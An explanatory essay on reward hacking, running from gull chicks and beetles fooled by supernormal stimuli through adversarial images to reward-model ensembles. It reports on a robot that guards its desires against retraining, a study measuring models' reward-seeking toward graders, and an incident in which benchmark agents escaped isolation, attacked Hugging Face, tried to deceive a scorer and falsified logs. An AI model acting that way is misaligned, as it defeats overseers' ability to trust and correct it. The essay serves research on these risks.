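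The superior colliculus also influences the cortex. In *Contributions of primate superior colliculus to face processing in temporal cortex*, Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2025) silenced the colliculus and found that face-selective neurons in the cortex became less selective, mainly in the first 70 to 140 milliseconds. Krauzlis, who led the work, suggests in the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover new face detecting brain circuit* that the early circuit may drive the development of more advanced face recognition.

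There is less evidence for neurons that detect smiles than for neurons that detect faces. In *Processing of facial expressions in primate superior colliculus neurons*, Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026) found that expressions changed the early responses of only 10 to 15% of neurons, while about 50% preferred faces. Most of the expression-sensitive neurons responded most to threat or fear. A preprint from September, *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, separates these neurons into two groups that hardly overlap, one that prefers threat early and another that prefers fear later. Neither report describes a group that prefers friendly faces.

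The evidence for smiles comes mostly from a simulation. Méndez, Celeghin and colleagues (2022), in *A deep neural network model of the primate superior colliculus*, built a network that imitates the direct route from the eye to the colliculus and trained it to recognise expressions. It sorted neutral, happy and sad faces better than chance but far from perfectly, much like people with damage to the primary visual cortex. Because they trained the network on labelled expressions, the result shows that the route could carry the information, but not that an innate circuit uses it. The silencing experiment in monkeys also makes it less certain that the direct route contributes much in a healthy adult.

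### Gull chicks and beer bottles

The animals described so far responded to crude substitutes. A *supernormal stimulus* is an artificial stimulus that draws a stronger innate response than the natural object does. Kobylkov and Vallortigara use the term for schematic faces, because their plain dark shapes trigger the face detector more cleanly than photographs with uneven lighting do.

The classic example is the herring gull chick. An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip. The chick pecks at the spot, and the parent regurgitates food. In *On the Stimulus Situation Releasing the Begging Response in the Newly Hatched Herring Gull Chick*, Tinbergen and Perdeck (1950) showed chicks models and counted the pecks, separately varying the colour of the spot, the colour of the bill and the shape of the head. A thin red rod with three white bands, which looks nothing like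 a gull, drew about a quarter more pecks than a lifelike model of a gull's head.

In *Niko Tinbergen and the red patch on the herring gull's bill*, Carel ten Cate (2009) found in Tinbergen's early publications that chicks had at first pecked more at a black spot than at a red one. Tinbergen thought the chicks had probably grown used to the red-spotted model because he had shown it to them far more often than the others. He corrected the figures using a further test, but left the correction out of his later accounts. When ten Cate and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fairer design, the chicks did peck most at red. This supports Tinbergen's claim about the spot, but the experiment didn't repeat the test with the banded rod.

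*Beetles on the bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) describes an accidental case in which males of a large Australian jewel beetle tried to mate with discarded brown beer bottles. The glass was shiny and close to the female's colour, and small bumps near the base reflected light much as her wing cases do. Gwynne and Rentz laid four bottles on open ground, and two had attracted beetles within half an hour. They saw six males mount bottles in all, and the males stayed until someone removed them. Ants were attacking one male as he tried to mate. A wine bottle of a different brown, without the bumps, attracted none.

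Six beetles are a small sample, and nobody counted how many males would have chosen a real female over a bottle. But the observation illustrates how a detector can be reliable for a very long time and then fail when the environment changes. Before people made bottles, a large, brown, shiny, dimpled object on the ground was almost certainly a female beetle.

### Enquist and Arak's hidden preferences

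In 1993, Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak used neural networks to study why a detector would respond most to a supernormal stimulus, something its owner's ancestors never met. Their paper, *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, appeared two decades before the experiments on adversarial images of ostriches and trucks.

Enquist and Arak used simple neural networks to model female birds. Each network had a small grid of light-sensitive cells, a layer of intermediate units and one output, which represented the female's readiness to mate. The researchers changed the connections at random and kept the networks that were better at accepting males of their own species, which had long tails, and rejecting other patterns. After many generations, the networks recognised their males well. But they responded even more strongly to some pictures that had not been used in the selection.

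A simplified version with one measurement makes the reason clear. Suppose that males of the right species have tails 4 cm long, males of another species have tails 2 cm long, and a female's score is

score = 2 × (tail length in cm) − 6.

The right male scores 2 and the wrong one −2, so the female never makes a mistake. A male with an 8 cm tail would score 10, but no such male existed, so selection never acted on her response to one. Enquist and Arak called such responses hidden preferences. They arise for the same reason that a network confidently labels images unlike any photograph.

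In a further step, the males' appearance evolved too. Males varied slightly at random, and those that drew the strongest response left the most offspring. Over the generations, they developed exaggerated appearances that exploited the females' hidden preferences. Small changes that raised the score became more common, without the males having to understand the female's network or compute a gradient through it. Reward-driven learning finds errors in a trigger in the same way.

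The simulation differs from a frozen trigger because the females could also evolve. A female that often mated with the wrong species would leave fewer offspring, so such errors would become rarer. A smile detector that engineers have frozen does not change, however often the robot fools it.

Some biologists thought the networks were too simple to support general conclusions about animals, as Dawkins and Guilford argued in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* (1995). Later experiments with large image classifiers answer part of this objection by showing that hidden preferences aren't confined to tiny networks, but they don't show how strong such preferences are in a real bird.

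### Images evolved for a single neuron

Neuroscientists can now run a similar search on a living brain. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network Reveals Neuronal Coding Principles and Neuronal Preferences*, worked with neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, an area that responds to complex objects. The search had four steps:

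1. A computer produced a set of random codes, and an image-generating network turned each code into a picture.
2. The monkey viewed the pictures while electrodes recorded how strongly the neuron fired.
3. The computer kept the codes that had drawn the strongest firing, recombined them and changed them slightly at random.
4. The new codes produced the next set of pictures, and the cycle repeated.

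The method uses only the neuron's output, much as the evolutionary search used only the classifier's output to produce images it confidently labelled "baseball" although they showed no ball. The evolved pictures generally made the neurons fire more than the natural photographs the researchers tried. Some resembled animals or people the monkey knew, and others were combinations of shapes, colours and textures that fitted no obvious category.

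Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, recorded how neurons in monkeys' V4, an intermediate visual area, responded to several hundred natural images, and fitted a neural network to predict those responses. They then used the network's gradients to change images step by step to raise the predicted firing of a chosen site, and showed the resulting images to the monkeys. At a typical site, the best synthetic images produced a response roughly 40% above the highest response to any of the natural images.

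This excess is modest compared with the lead that gibberish had over GPT-5's answers on a reward model, though the comparison is loose because the units differ. One physical reason to expect a smaller excess in brains is that a neuron can fire only so many times a second, whereas a reward model's raw score has no fixed maximum. The limit on firing works like a cap on reward. The excess also depends on which natural images were tested, since a larger collection might have included a photograph that did better.

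Brains and artificial networks are harder to compare on small changes to an image, because experimenters can't directly measure the gradient of a real neuron. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) got around this by designing the changes with a network that models the neurons, then recording how much they altered the activity of neurons in monkeys (*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*). The neurons were about as sensitive as the units of artificial networks hardened with adversarial training. That is more sensitive than one would expect if primate vision were almost impossible to fool. But a monkey's judgement draws on a great many neurons, so errors in single neurons need not make the monkey misperceive the image.

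### Do images built for networks fool people?

To test whether adversarial images change human perception itself, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed them to people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They made image changes that fooled several networks at once, after giving the networks a first stage that imitates the blur of the human retina. People saw each image for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a patterned mask, and had to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

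The altered images made people more likely to choose the category the changes were meant to suggest. This happened even when the picture belonged to neither category, so the changes did more than make a real cat harder to recognise. As a control, the researchers flipped the same pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture, and it had much less effect despite being equally strong. The changes could be as large as 32 steps on a scale of 255, four times the limit in the standard test for small colour photographs, and a careful viewer could see them.

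In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, though the photograph might not contain one. People picked the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps in 255. A participant who slightly favoured one of two vase pictures as more cat-like didn't believe that either showed a cat, whereas an ordinary network can assign the wrong category with near certainty.

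Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, produced larger effects by designing the changes with hardened networks, whose errors are closer to people's. These changes could strongly alter which category people reported, though they were still small compared with the usual difference between two photographs. The earlier, weaker results may therefore partly reflect the networks that researchers used to design the changes, and not only the robustness of human vision.

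These experiments suggest that human vision shares some of the features that networks use, and that a search can exploit them. But nobody in these studies searched directly on a person's perception with anything like the thousands of gradient steps that researchers use on networks. The results therefore don't show how well a human brain would resist a search as thorough as those that fooled image classifiers.

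### Searches that other animals and companies run

A gull chick can't calculate which changes to a bill would make it peck more, and it can't make a red rod. In the clearest failures of innate detectors, the search for stimuli that fool them usually took place outside the animal, and often benefited someone else.

Some of these searches are evolutionary, as in Enquist and Arak's model. Lorenzi and Vallortigara's *Evolutionary and Neural Bases of the Sense of Animacy* describes the owl butterfly, whose wings have two large markings like an owl's eyes. In an experiment, great tits, which eat insects, showed as much aversion to such markings as to the eyes of a real owl. The tentacled snake exploits a reflex that makes many fish bend and dart away from a disturbance in the water. It feigns an approach with its body on one side of the fish and strikes on the other, where the fish usually arrives.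 Both tricks evolved through natural selection among variations over many generations, and both harm the animal whose detector is fooled.

People can search much faster. Hinde and Barden (1985), in *The evolution of the teddy bear*, measured bears from different decades and found that foreheads had become larger and snouts shorter, which made the bears look more like babies. Manufacturers didn't need a theory of infant faces for this to happen, as long as the best-selling bears shaped the next year's designs.

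A website can show two versions of a picture to many visitors and keep the one that more of them click. If it repeats this with small changes, it is running the same kind of search as Ponce and colleagues, with clicks in place of a neuron's firing. Each visitor contributes only a few trials, but the company can combine everyone's. The search is still weaker than a gradient attack, because each trial takes human time and clicks depend on much more than an innate detector.

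An artificial learner could both receive the reward and search for inputs that trigger it, and copies of it could share their results, as the thousand household robots did. The evidence from animals is therefore only partly reassuring. Most animals live among natural objects that they can hardly alter, and their detectors have not had to withstand a capable search by the animal itself. People come closest to such a learner, because they can make things to please themselves and can understand why those things please them.

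### Would an animal work for the fake?

To call something a reward, researchers need to show that an animal repeats a behaviour because of what follows it. Newborns' eye movements don't show this, because a baby might look at three squares by reflex without becoming any more likely to do whatever brought them into view. The colliculus connects to the midbrain's dopamine neurons, which are closely involved in reward, but the face recordings didn't test whether the signal reaches those neurons.

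The work on single neurons is even further from showing that an animal can fool its own rewards. A neuron in V4 or the inferotemporal cortex helps to represent what the monkey sees, and strong firing there isn't necessarily pleasant or reinforcing. The monkeys also didn't choose the images, because a computer ran the search. An experiment closer to the household robot example would let the monkey select the next picture and record whether its choices moved towards the one the neuron responded to most. Similarly, the people who judged photographs of vases gained nothing from a picture that looked slightly more like a cat.

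An animal attracted to a fake may not take it for the real thing. Rhesus monkeys look at illusory faces in everyday objects but, according to Kobylkov and Vallortigara, don't seem to recognise them explicitly as faces. The detector and the rest of the brain can classify the same thing differently, as in the example of the robot and the painted wall.

The beetles' persistence and the chicks' pecking are better evidence of motivation, although both could be fixed responses that the stimulus triggers. Lorenzi and Vallortigara recount experiments in which infant monkeys consistently chose a cloth-covered substitute mother without milk over a wire one that fed them. But the monkeys gave up little by choosing the cloth mother, because they could visit the wire one when they were hungry.

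Bateson and Reese (1969) came closest to testing whether an animal can find a stimulus it prefers to the natural one, in *The reinforcing properties of conspicuous stimuli in the imprinting situation*. They gave day-old chicks and ducklings a pedal that switched on a rotating, flashing light. The birds were at the age when they would normally form an attachment to their mother, and they learned to step on the pedal to see the light, even though it looked very little like a hen. Bateson and Reese chose the light themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether a bird that could vary the display would have found something it preferred to a real hen.

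## Would a learner that could fool its own trigger choose to?

Bateson and Reese's chicks could learn to press the pedal only after they had stepped on it and seen the light come on. A learner that plans ahead can also consider actions it has never tried. The household robot could in principle work out that hanging a striped towel on a chair would fire its smile detector, even if it had never hung one there. Whether it would then hang the towel depends on what it has learned to want.

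### How a planning robot chooses

Suppose the robot is deciding what to do in the morning. It imagines several plans, predicts where each would lead and picks the one its value function rates highest. The smile detector plays no part in this choice because it scores only images from the camera. Byrnes describes planning this way in *Reward Function Design*. The reward function can correct the value function only after the learner has carried out a plan.

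For example, say that making breakfast earns 40 points in smiles, and that the towel would fire the detector for long enough to earn 100. A robot that has never seen the towel on the chair might value it at 0, so it makes breakfast. Now suppose the towel lands on the chair by accident, and the robot learns by a simple rule:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward received − old value).

The first accident raises the towel's value to 10 and the second to 19. After the fifth it is 41, and the robot starts hanging the towel there itself.

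Simply knowing about the towel would not have the same effect. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes learning about the world from learning what to want. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda still wants the same things as before. Similarly, a robot could read in its manual that striped towels fire the detector and still have no interest in towels.

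The manual would matter to a robot that already valued high detector scores for their own sake. An untried exploit could also attract the robot if it resembled something the robot valued. A photograph of a grinning owner closely resembles a grinning owner, so the value function might rate it highly from the start.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher with a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, doubts that learners will usually care much about reward itself. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. For example, it would choose the reward of eating pizza over the pizza itself.

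Turner argues that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. When the taste of pizza produces reward, for example, the brain strengthens earlier thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Few of these thoughts are about reward, and learning can't strengthen a thought that never occurred. Similarly, a robot whose owner presses a reward button when it puts away rubbish learns to notice rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. It may later discover that the button produces the reward, but by then it wants tidy rooms. It can also foresee that pressing the button would teach it to press buttons instead of tidying, which gives it a reason to leave the button alone.

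Turner rejects the common reply that training must produce learners that seek reward because it selects for high reward. He argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching the one red object in a room, a robot that likes red objects does as well as one that likes reward. He adds that evolution selected people for reproductive success without making it their main goal. Some algorithms have been proven to end up with the reward-maximising policy, but Turner says that if those theorems applied to people, everyone would eventually travel across the world to take cocaine. The theorems assume far more thorough exploration than any real learner could survive.

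Turner has also considered a machine whose overseer watches it by webcam and presses the reward button whenever it makes her smile. He expects it to learn many separate habits that used to precede smiles, such as telling a joke when someone is near. He doubts it would care mainly about smiles or reward, though he is unsure what it would want. Critics reply that a planner with a few simple goals is more compact than a large collection of habits, so training on varied tasks may favour the planner. No experiment has settled this disagreement.

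Byrnes's example of addictive drugs supports Turner's view that a learner may not be motivated to seek what would reward it. Many people avoid a drug they would enjoy because they don't want to become addicted. In Byrnes's terms, the drug would score high on their reward function but not on their value function, which determines what they do. Some people also change their own rewards. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect. But the people who need these medicines have already tried the drug, which made it much harder to avoid.

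Turner concedes that people care about reward to some extent. He thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. In 2023 he added a note that the essay concerns methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without a learned model of the world to plan with. He believes the main lessons also hold for planners, but that the details of the method affect which values develop. A later post, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. It calls for proofs or experiments showing which algorithms these are.

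### How a robot comes to want a false positive

Even if Turner is right, the robot may still end up hanging the towel, because it doesn't have to care about reward to do so. Five rewards after the towel fell on the chair strengthened towel-hanging, just as earlier rewards strengthened breakfast-making. Turner expects learners to value whatever accompanied reward in the past, which for this robot includes the towel. The robot arm that learned to open the wrong drawer didn't need to care about reward either, since it already made that mistake in one attempt out of seven.

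Turner considers a machine that presses its reward button by accident early in training. He advises keeping the button away from the machine until it can foresee the consequences of pressing it. This works for a button because the designers know where it is, but they can't keep the robot away from objects that falsely trigger its detector without knowing which objects those are.

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that trained classifiers are notorious for strange outputs on unfamiliar inputs, and that reinforcement learning will discover and exploit them. This requires only the ordinary correction of predictions. Suppose the robot initially values pleasing its owner. When she smiles in a dark hallway and the detector misses it, the robot gets less reward than it predicted, so it comes to value pleasing her in the dark less. When the towel triggers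 the detector, the robot gets more reward than it predicted, so it comes to value the towel more. Whenever the trigger and the intended situation differ, the update moves the robot's desires towards the trigger.

Byrnes thinks the robot is unlikely to learn the simple rule "please the owner" and ignore the exceptions, as we might hope it would, because learners already handle exceptions that affect reward. His example is MuZero, a game-playing program whose value function can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. A more capable learner should have no difficulty learning "please the owner, or hang up the towel".

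However, only exploits that the robot has experienced can change its value function in this way. Byrnes accepts that training rarely finds the best possible policy in a complex world. A robot that understood the danger might also avoid an exploit on purpose, which Byrnes calls "deliberate incomplete exploration". As an example, he says he has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted.

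Byrnes also has a general reason to expect such avoidance. A man halfway through a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is, because taking it would lead him to abandon the campaign. A robot with plans for its owner's future has a similar reason to protect its current desires. Byrnes considers this a strong tendency but not a certainty, since people often welcome changes in what they want as they grow older.

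The robot can protect itself only from exploits it knows about. If it has never suspected the towel, it gets the first reward before it can refuse. But after one accident, the towel is still worth only 10 points to it and breakfast 40, so a robot that understood what was happening could throw the towel away. After five accidents, the same wish to protect its desires would lead it to guard the towel from anyone who tried to retrain it.

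### Over-sculpting and under-sculpting

Byrnes describes reward as sculpting a learner's desires. *Over-sculpting* means letting this continue until the desires fit the reward function too well, including its errors. One response is to let the smile detector shape the robot's desires for a year and then turn those updates off. The robot could still learn about the world and make plans, and Byrnes thinks it could remain very capable. But if the updates stop too soon or in the wrong situations, the robot is *under-sculpted*, which causes other problems.

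In ordinary machine learning, stopping training early helps when a network learns the real pattern first and the noise later. Byrnes doubts that desires develop in this order. He expects a learner to pick up "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because the other person's annoyance is immediate and visible. A smile detector has the same problem, because a grin in front of the camera predicts reward better than the owner's state of mind does. A robot that stopped learning after one week might therefore already care about grins instead of the owner.

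Freezing also makes the robot's desires depend on the order of its experiences. Suppose one of two identical robots sees the towel in its first month and the other sees it in its second year. If the designers turn off updates after a year, only the first robot will want the towel permanently. Byrnes calls this a minor problem because designers can still make some guesses about the outcome. He notes that a fully sculpted learner is easier to predict in one way, because the designers can read the reward function and ask what would score highly.

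He considers *concept extrapolation* the major problem. Suppose the updates stop when the robot really wants its owner to be pleased. Its concept of a pleased owner is a bundle of associations, including a smile, a relaxed voice and a person in the armchair. Years later the owner dies, and her family installs a lifelike animated portrait that smiles and chats. The portrait fits some of the associations but not others. A person unsure what to think of it could consider it from several angles and notice an innate emotional reaction to each thought. The robot has no such reactions, so its answer depends on details of its code. It might settle on a preference more or less at random, or become indifferent. If the designers turn the updates back on, the smile detector determines the outcome, and it fires at the portrait.

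A commenter objected that language models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from their training. Byrnes anticipates a similar objection in his post, arguing that such cases aren't really new to a language model because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. They disagree partly about how much the future will differ from existing text, which is hard to test in advance.

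Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution, but he thinks turning off only some updates is more promising than turning off all of them. Songbirds seem to do something like this, according to Marblestone's essay in Asterisk. When a young bird practises alone, its dopamine neurons signal how close each note comes to a song it has memorised from an older bird. When it sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, so the song stops changing.

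Byrnes suggests that human compassion works in a similar way. He proposes that the brain has a learned model that detects other people and updates only when innate detectors for faces, voices or touch show that someone is present. At other times the model keeps working without learning, so people still care about absent friends. Without this restriction, they would gradually learn that hurting an absent friend brings them no penalty.

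### Thought assessors and imagined approval

For compassion to work at a distance, a thought must be able to trigger reward. Byrnes's *thought assessors* are learned predictors that would make this possible. Each one predicts a particular signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal for goosebumps, laughter or crying. Many neurons from the learning subsystem feed into an assessor at first, but it keeps only the connections that improve its predictions and weakens the others. Marblestone writes that a brain might contain hundreds or thousands of assessors, including one that estimates how rewarding a thought is overall.

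Laughter shows how an assessor can extend an innate reaction. On this theory, an innate circuit makes a baby laugh when it detects a little danger in an otherwise safe setting, as in tickling or peekaboo. The laughter assessor learns which thoughts come before this reaction. Years later it responds to jokes and awkward social situations, which the innate circuit could not have recognised.

An assessor can also trigger the reaction it has learned to predict. Byrnes gives the example of a large spider to show why this is useful. The steering subsystem can detect a spider in view, but not one that has crawled under the bed. If the penalty came only from visible spiders, people could avoid it by closing their eyes. An assessor trained on visible spiders also responds to the thought of a hidden one, and the steering subsystem then produces a real penalty. Similarly, someone who realises an hour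 later that a confusing remark was a compliment can get the reward at that moment.

With a suitable assessor, the robot could no longer escape its danger detector by staring at a blank ceiling, because it would still know about the danger. But an assessor also creates a new loophole, since the learner may now get reward just by thinking the right thing.

Byrnes thinks people do this constantly with approval. When people imagine how a friend or idol would admire them, they get an immediate small reward, which he says they sometimes call pride. He wouldn't be surprised if a typical person did this 10,000 times a day, and he calls it an almost species-wide addiction. If the reward is meant for actual approval, each of these imagined cases is a false positive.

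Thought assessors therefore probably make rewards easier to fool. A robot needs a towel and a chair to fool its smile detector, and bad lighting may spoil the result. It needs only a suitable thought to fool an assessor, and it could try many thoughts in the time it takes to cross the room. The robot would produce the assessor's input itself, just as a language model writes the text its reward model scores.

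The damage would be limited partly because imagined approval is, as Byrnes describes it, only a faint echo of the real thing. An assessor can also learn from its mistakes when the steering subsystem supplies a correct signal, so imagined applause should become less rewarding if people never actually applaud. But this correction can fail when the assessor itself triggers the reaction it predicts, because no separate signal then shows that the prediction was wrong. Someone with a phobia may therefore still react strongly to harmless garden spiders after thousands of encounters.

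A learner that wants real approval also has a reason not to deceive itself. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes imagines loving the moon while a supervillain threatens to blow it up. He wouldn't choose to believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to his ceiling, because he would judge that plan by his current values, and he values the real moon. One reader replied that people deceive themselves like this all the time. Thought assessors are still a hypothesis, so nobody can yet measure how easily a machine built this way could fool itself.

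### Do trained agents act on their scorer?

Turner's argument assumes that a learner has few thoughts about reward when reward training starts. By then, language models have already read about reward in their first training on text, which teaches them that reward models exist and what tests of AI systems look like. *Demand characteristics* describes how this knowledge could lead them to seek reward. A model can use it to reason about what its trainers are rewarding, and if this reasoning earns higher scores, further training strengthens it. Turner has since accepted that his argument is weaker for language models because of this prior knowledge.

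Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They took several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capability and included no safety training. At each stage, they trained two copies of the model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the programming language Python, while the user or OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then asked both copies for code and calculated

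grader gap = (rate of comprehensions if the grader likes them) − (rate if the grader likes loops).

For example, if the first copy wrote comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

The gap tended to grow from early to late training. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, with no grader involved, the average gap stayed small. The effect also extended to honesty. In one test, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Whether the late-stage model kept its promise depended much more on which choice it believed the grader rewarded.

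To check their measure, the researchers applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit its graders. The gap was 86 points for this version and 33 for the unmodified model. This suggests that the measure detects the intended tendency, and that a model can side with the grader to some extent without being trained to cheat.

The graders in these experiments were fictional, so the models had no real classifier to fool. The results don't refute Turner, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only to protect some other goal. But the experiments show that training can make behaviour depend more on beliefs about the grader, and this dependence would make an untried exploit attractive to a learner that knew about it.

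An incident during an OpenAI test in July 2026 showed how far agents may go to satisfy a scorer. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

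The scorer was not a learned classifier. The agents had worked out how to compute their flags without using the weaknesses, but they believed that a model would read the records of their work and disqualify them. They spent days trying to deceive that model. OpenAI's version of the test did not run one, and it would have accepted the computed flags.

The incident is therefore evidence that agents may try to fool a classifier, though not that they can. At least 20% of the agents whose records METR examined showed a clear interest in altering those records, and about 7% falsified small parts of them. Most of these efforts would count as tampering with the scorer or its input rather than searching for an unusual input that an intact classifier misjudges.

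It is harder to say what the agents ultimately wanted. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that agents most often joined the attack to learn about the scorer, but that some wanted solutions to their tasks or access to shared tools. Some also risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, which is strange for an agent that cares only about its own score. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and warns that these agents were often unreliable. It also did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour.

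The agents had no experience of a successful cheat to learn from during the test. They read about the benchmark, formed a mistaken belief about its scorer and planned around that belief. A household robot that reasoned this way might start looking for ways to fool its smile detector after being given only a description of it, without first having five accidents with a towel.

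## How much protection does an ensemble give?

An agent looking for errors in its scorer needs to find only one it can exploit. Designers could make the search harder by separately training several classifiers, called an *ensemble*, and basing the reward on their combined scores. All the members have learned to recognise smiles, so they should agree about smiling people. If each makes different mistakes on other inputs, an input that fools one should get low scores from the rest, and their disagreement is a warning.

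### The mean, the minimum and a penalty for disagreement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores s_1 to s_k of k reward models:

mean = (s_1 + … + s_k)/k,

minimum = the lowest of s_1, …, s_k,

penalised mean = mean − λ × variance.

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement is penalized. Here are invented scores from five smile detectors, with λ at 0.5 and the household robot's threshold still at 2.2.

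| What the camera shows | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling owner | 3.0, 3.2, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |
| Striped towel | 18, −1, −2, 0, 1 | 3.2 | −2 | −24.7 |
| Wall of mouths | 6.0, 6.2, 5.8, 6.1, 5.9 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.99 |

Under the mean, the towel scores higher than the owner because one detector's huge error outweighs the other four detectors' reasonable scores. The minimum and the penalised mean both reject the towel. No rule rejects the wall of mouths, because all five detectors make the same mistake.

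Using the minimum score as the reward also makes a search for adversarial inputs harder to guide, because the reward rises only when the lowest score does. With the mean, raising any one score increases the reward, so the robot can work on the weakest detector alone.

Taking the minimum score also makes the ensemble miss more real smiles. If five detectors each miss 5% of real smiles independently, the minimum misses 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. This may be acceptable for a smile detector, because missed successes mostly slow learning down, as with the robot that had to put a mug on a coaster. An ensemble of danger detectors would need to use the *highest* score instead, because there the robot benefits from false negatives.

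Taking the minimum of the members' scores makes sense only if the scores share a scale. Only the differences between a preference model's scores have meaning, so one member might rate every answer ten points lower than the others and always supply the minimum. To address this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small penalty during training that pulls the scores of each compared pair towards a sum of zero.

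### Five detectors that are each wrong 1% of the time

Suppose each of the five detectors fires on 1% of smile-free images, and the robot gets its point only if all five fire. If their errors are independent, all five fire on 0.01^5 of these images, or one in ten billion. At 30 frames a second, the robot would see such an image about once every ten and a half years.

If a tenth of each detector's errors are common to all five, the detectors fail together on at least 0.1% of images, and the camera would produce such an image about every 33 seconds. The ensemble has then reduced the false positive rate by a factor of ten instead of a hundred million. Adding another five detectors with the same shared errors would hardly lower the rate further. Reward-driven learning also makes the remaining errors more common, because they are now the only errors that produce reward.

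Even unrelated detectors can fail together if somebody searches for an input that fools them all. Suppose an ensemble has five linear detectors like the one that gave an empty sofa a score of −3, each with 10,000 weights of 0.01 or −0.01 in its own random pattern. An attacker can change each pixel in the direction that raises the scores of most of the five. For any one detector, this raises the score at about 69% of pixels and lowers it at 31%, so its score rises by 38% as much as it would under an attack designed for it alone. The attacker therefore has to shift every pixel by about 0.14 to fool all five detectors, compared with 0.052 to fool one.

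The necessary shift grows roughly with the square root of the number of unrelated detectors, so 20 of them would require a shift of about 0.3. Such an ensemble offers protection, but much less than you would expect from the figure of one in ten billion.

Real networks can share weaknesses, and some of the adversarial digits that Szegedy and colleagues made for one network also fooled others. In their test with two small networks, most of the digits made for one did not fool the other, so a second network would have caught them. But a learner rewarded by an ensemble receives the combined score, so its search targets all the members from the start, much as Elsayed and colleagues targeted several networks at once.

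One possible explanation for transfer is that networks trained on photographs of smiles may all learn the same fragile features, of the kind Ilyas and colleagues described. An image that exaggerates such a feature could then fool every network in the ensemble.

### Five reward models with different random seeds

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in 2023 in a set-up similar to that of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels, because people who compare answers disagree about that often. They then trained five small reward models on identical data. The models differed only in their random seeds, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the last layer.

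In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, an ensemble of 44-million-parameter reward models gave a final true reward about 30% higher than a single model did. With the flipped labels, the gain was about 75%. Selecting answers by the ensemble's minimum score or penalised mean score produced no overoptimization in either case, but selecting by the plain mean did with the flipped labels.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the penalised mean reduced it, but they eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01), which barely lowered the true reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and this stronger penalty made the final policy considerably worse.

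The researchers also measured how much the five members disagreed during training with noisy labels. The variance of their scores grew about two and a half times when the policy learned from the plain mean, but by only about 20% with the penalty for variance. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was moving towards answers that some members scored too highly, which is the kind of error an ensemble can detect. An ensemble of four members did about as well as one of five.

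These are good results but, like those of Gao and colleagues, they can't reveal mistakes that the gold model shares with the small ones.

### Does it matter where the members come from?

A reward model usually starts as a language model that has learned general patterns from a large collection of text during *pretraining*. *Fine-tuning* on people's comparisons of answers then teaches it to score answers. The five reward models in each of Coste and colleagues' ensembles shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that this left the models too similar.

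To find out, they pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times for each of three tasks. The resulting 25 reward models per size and task let them compare ensembles of five separately pretrained models with ensembles of five models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

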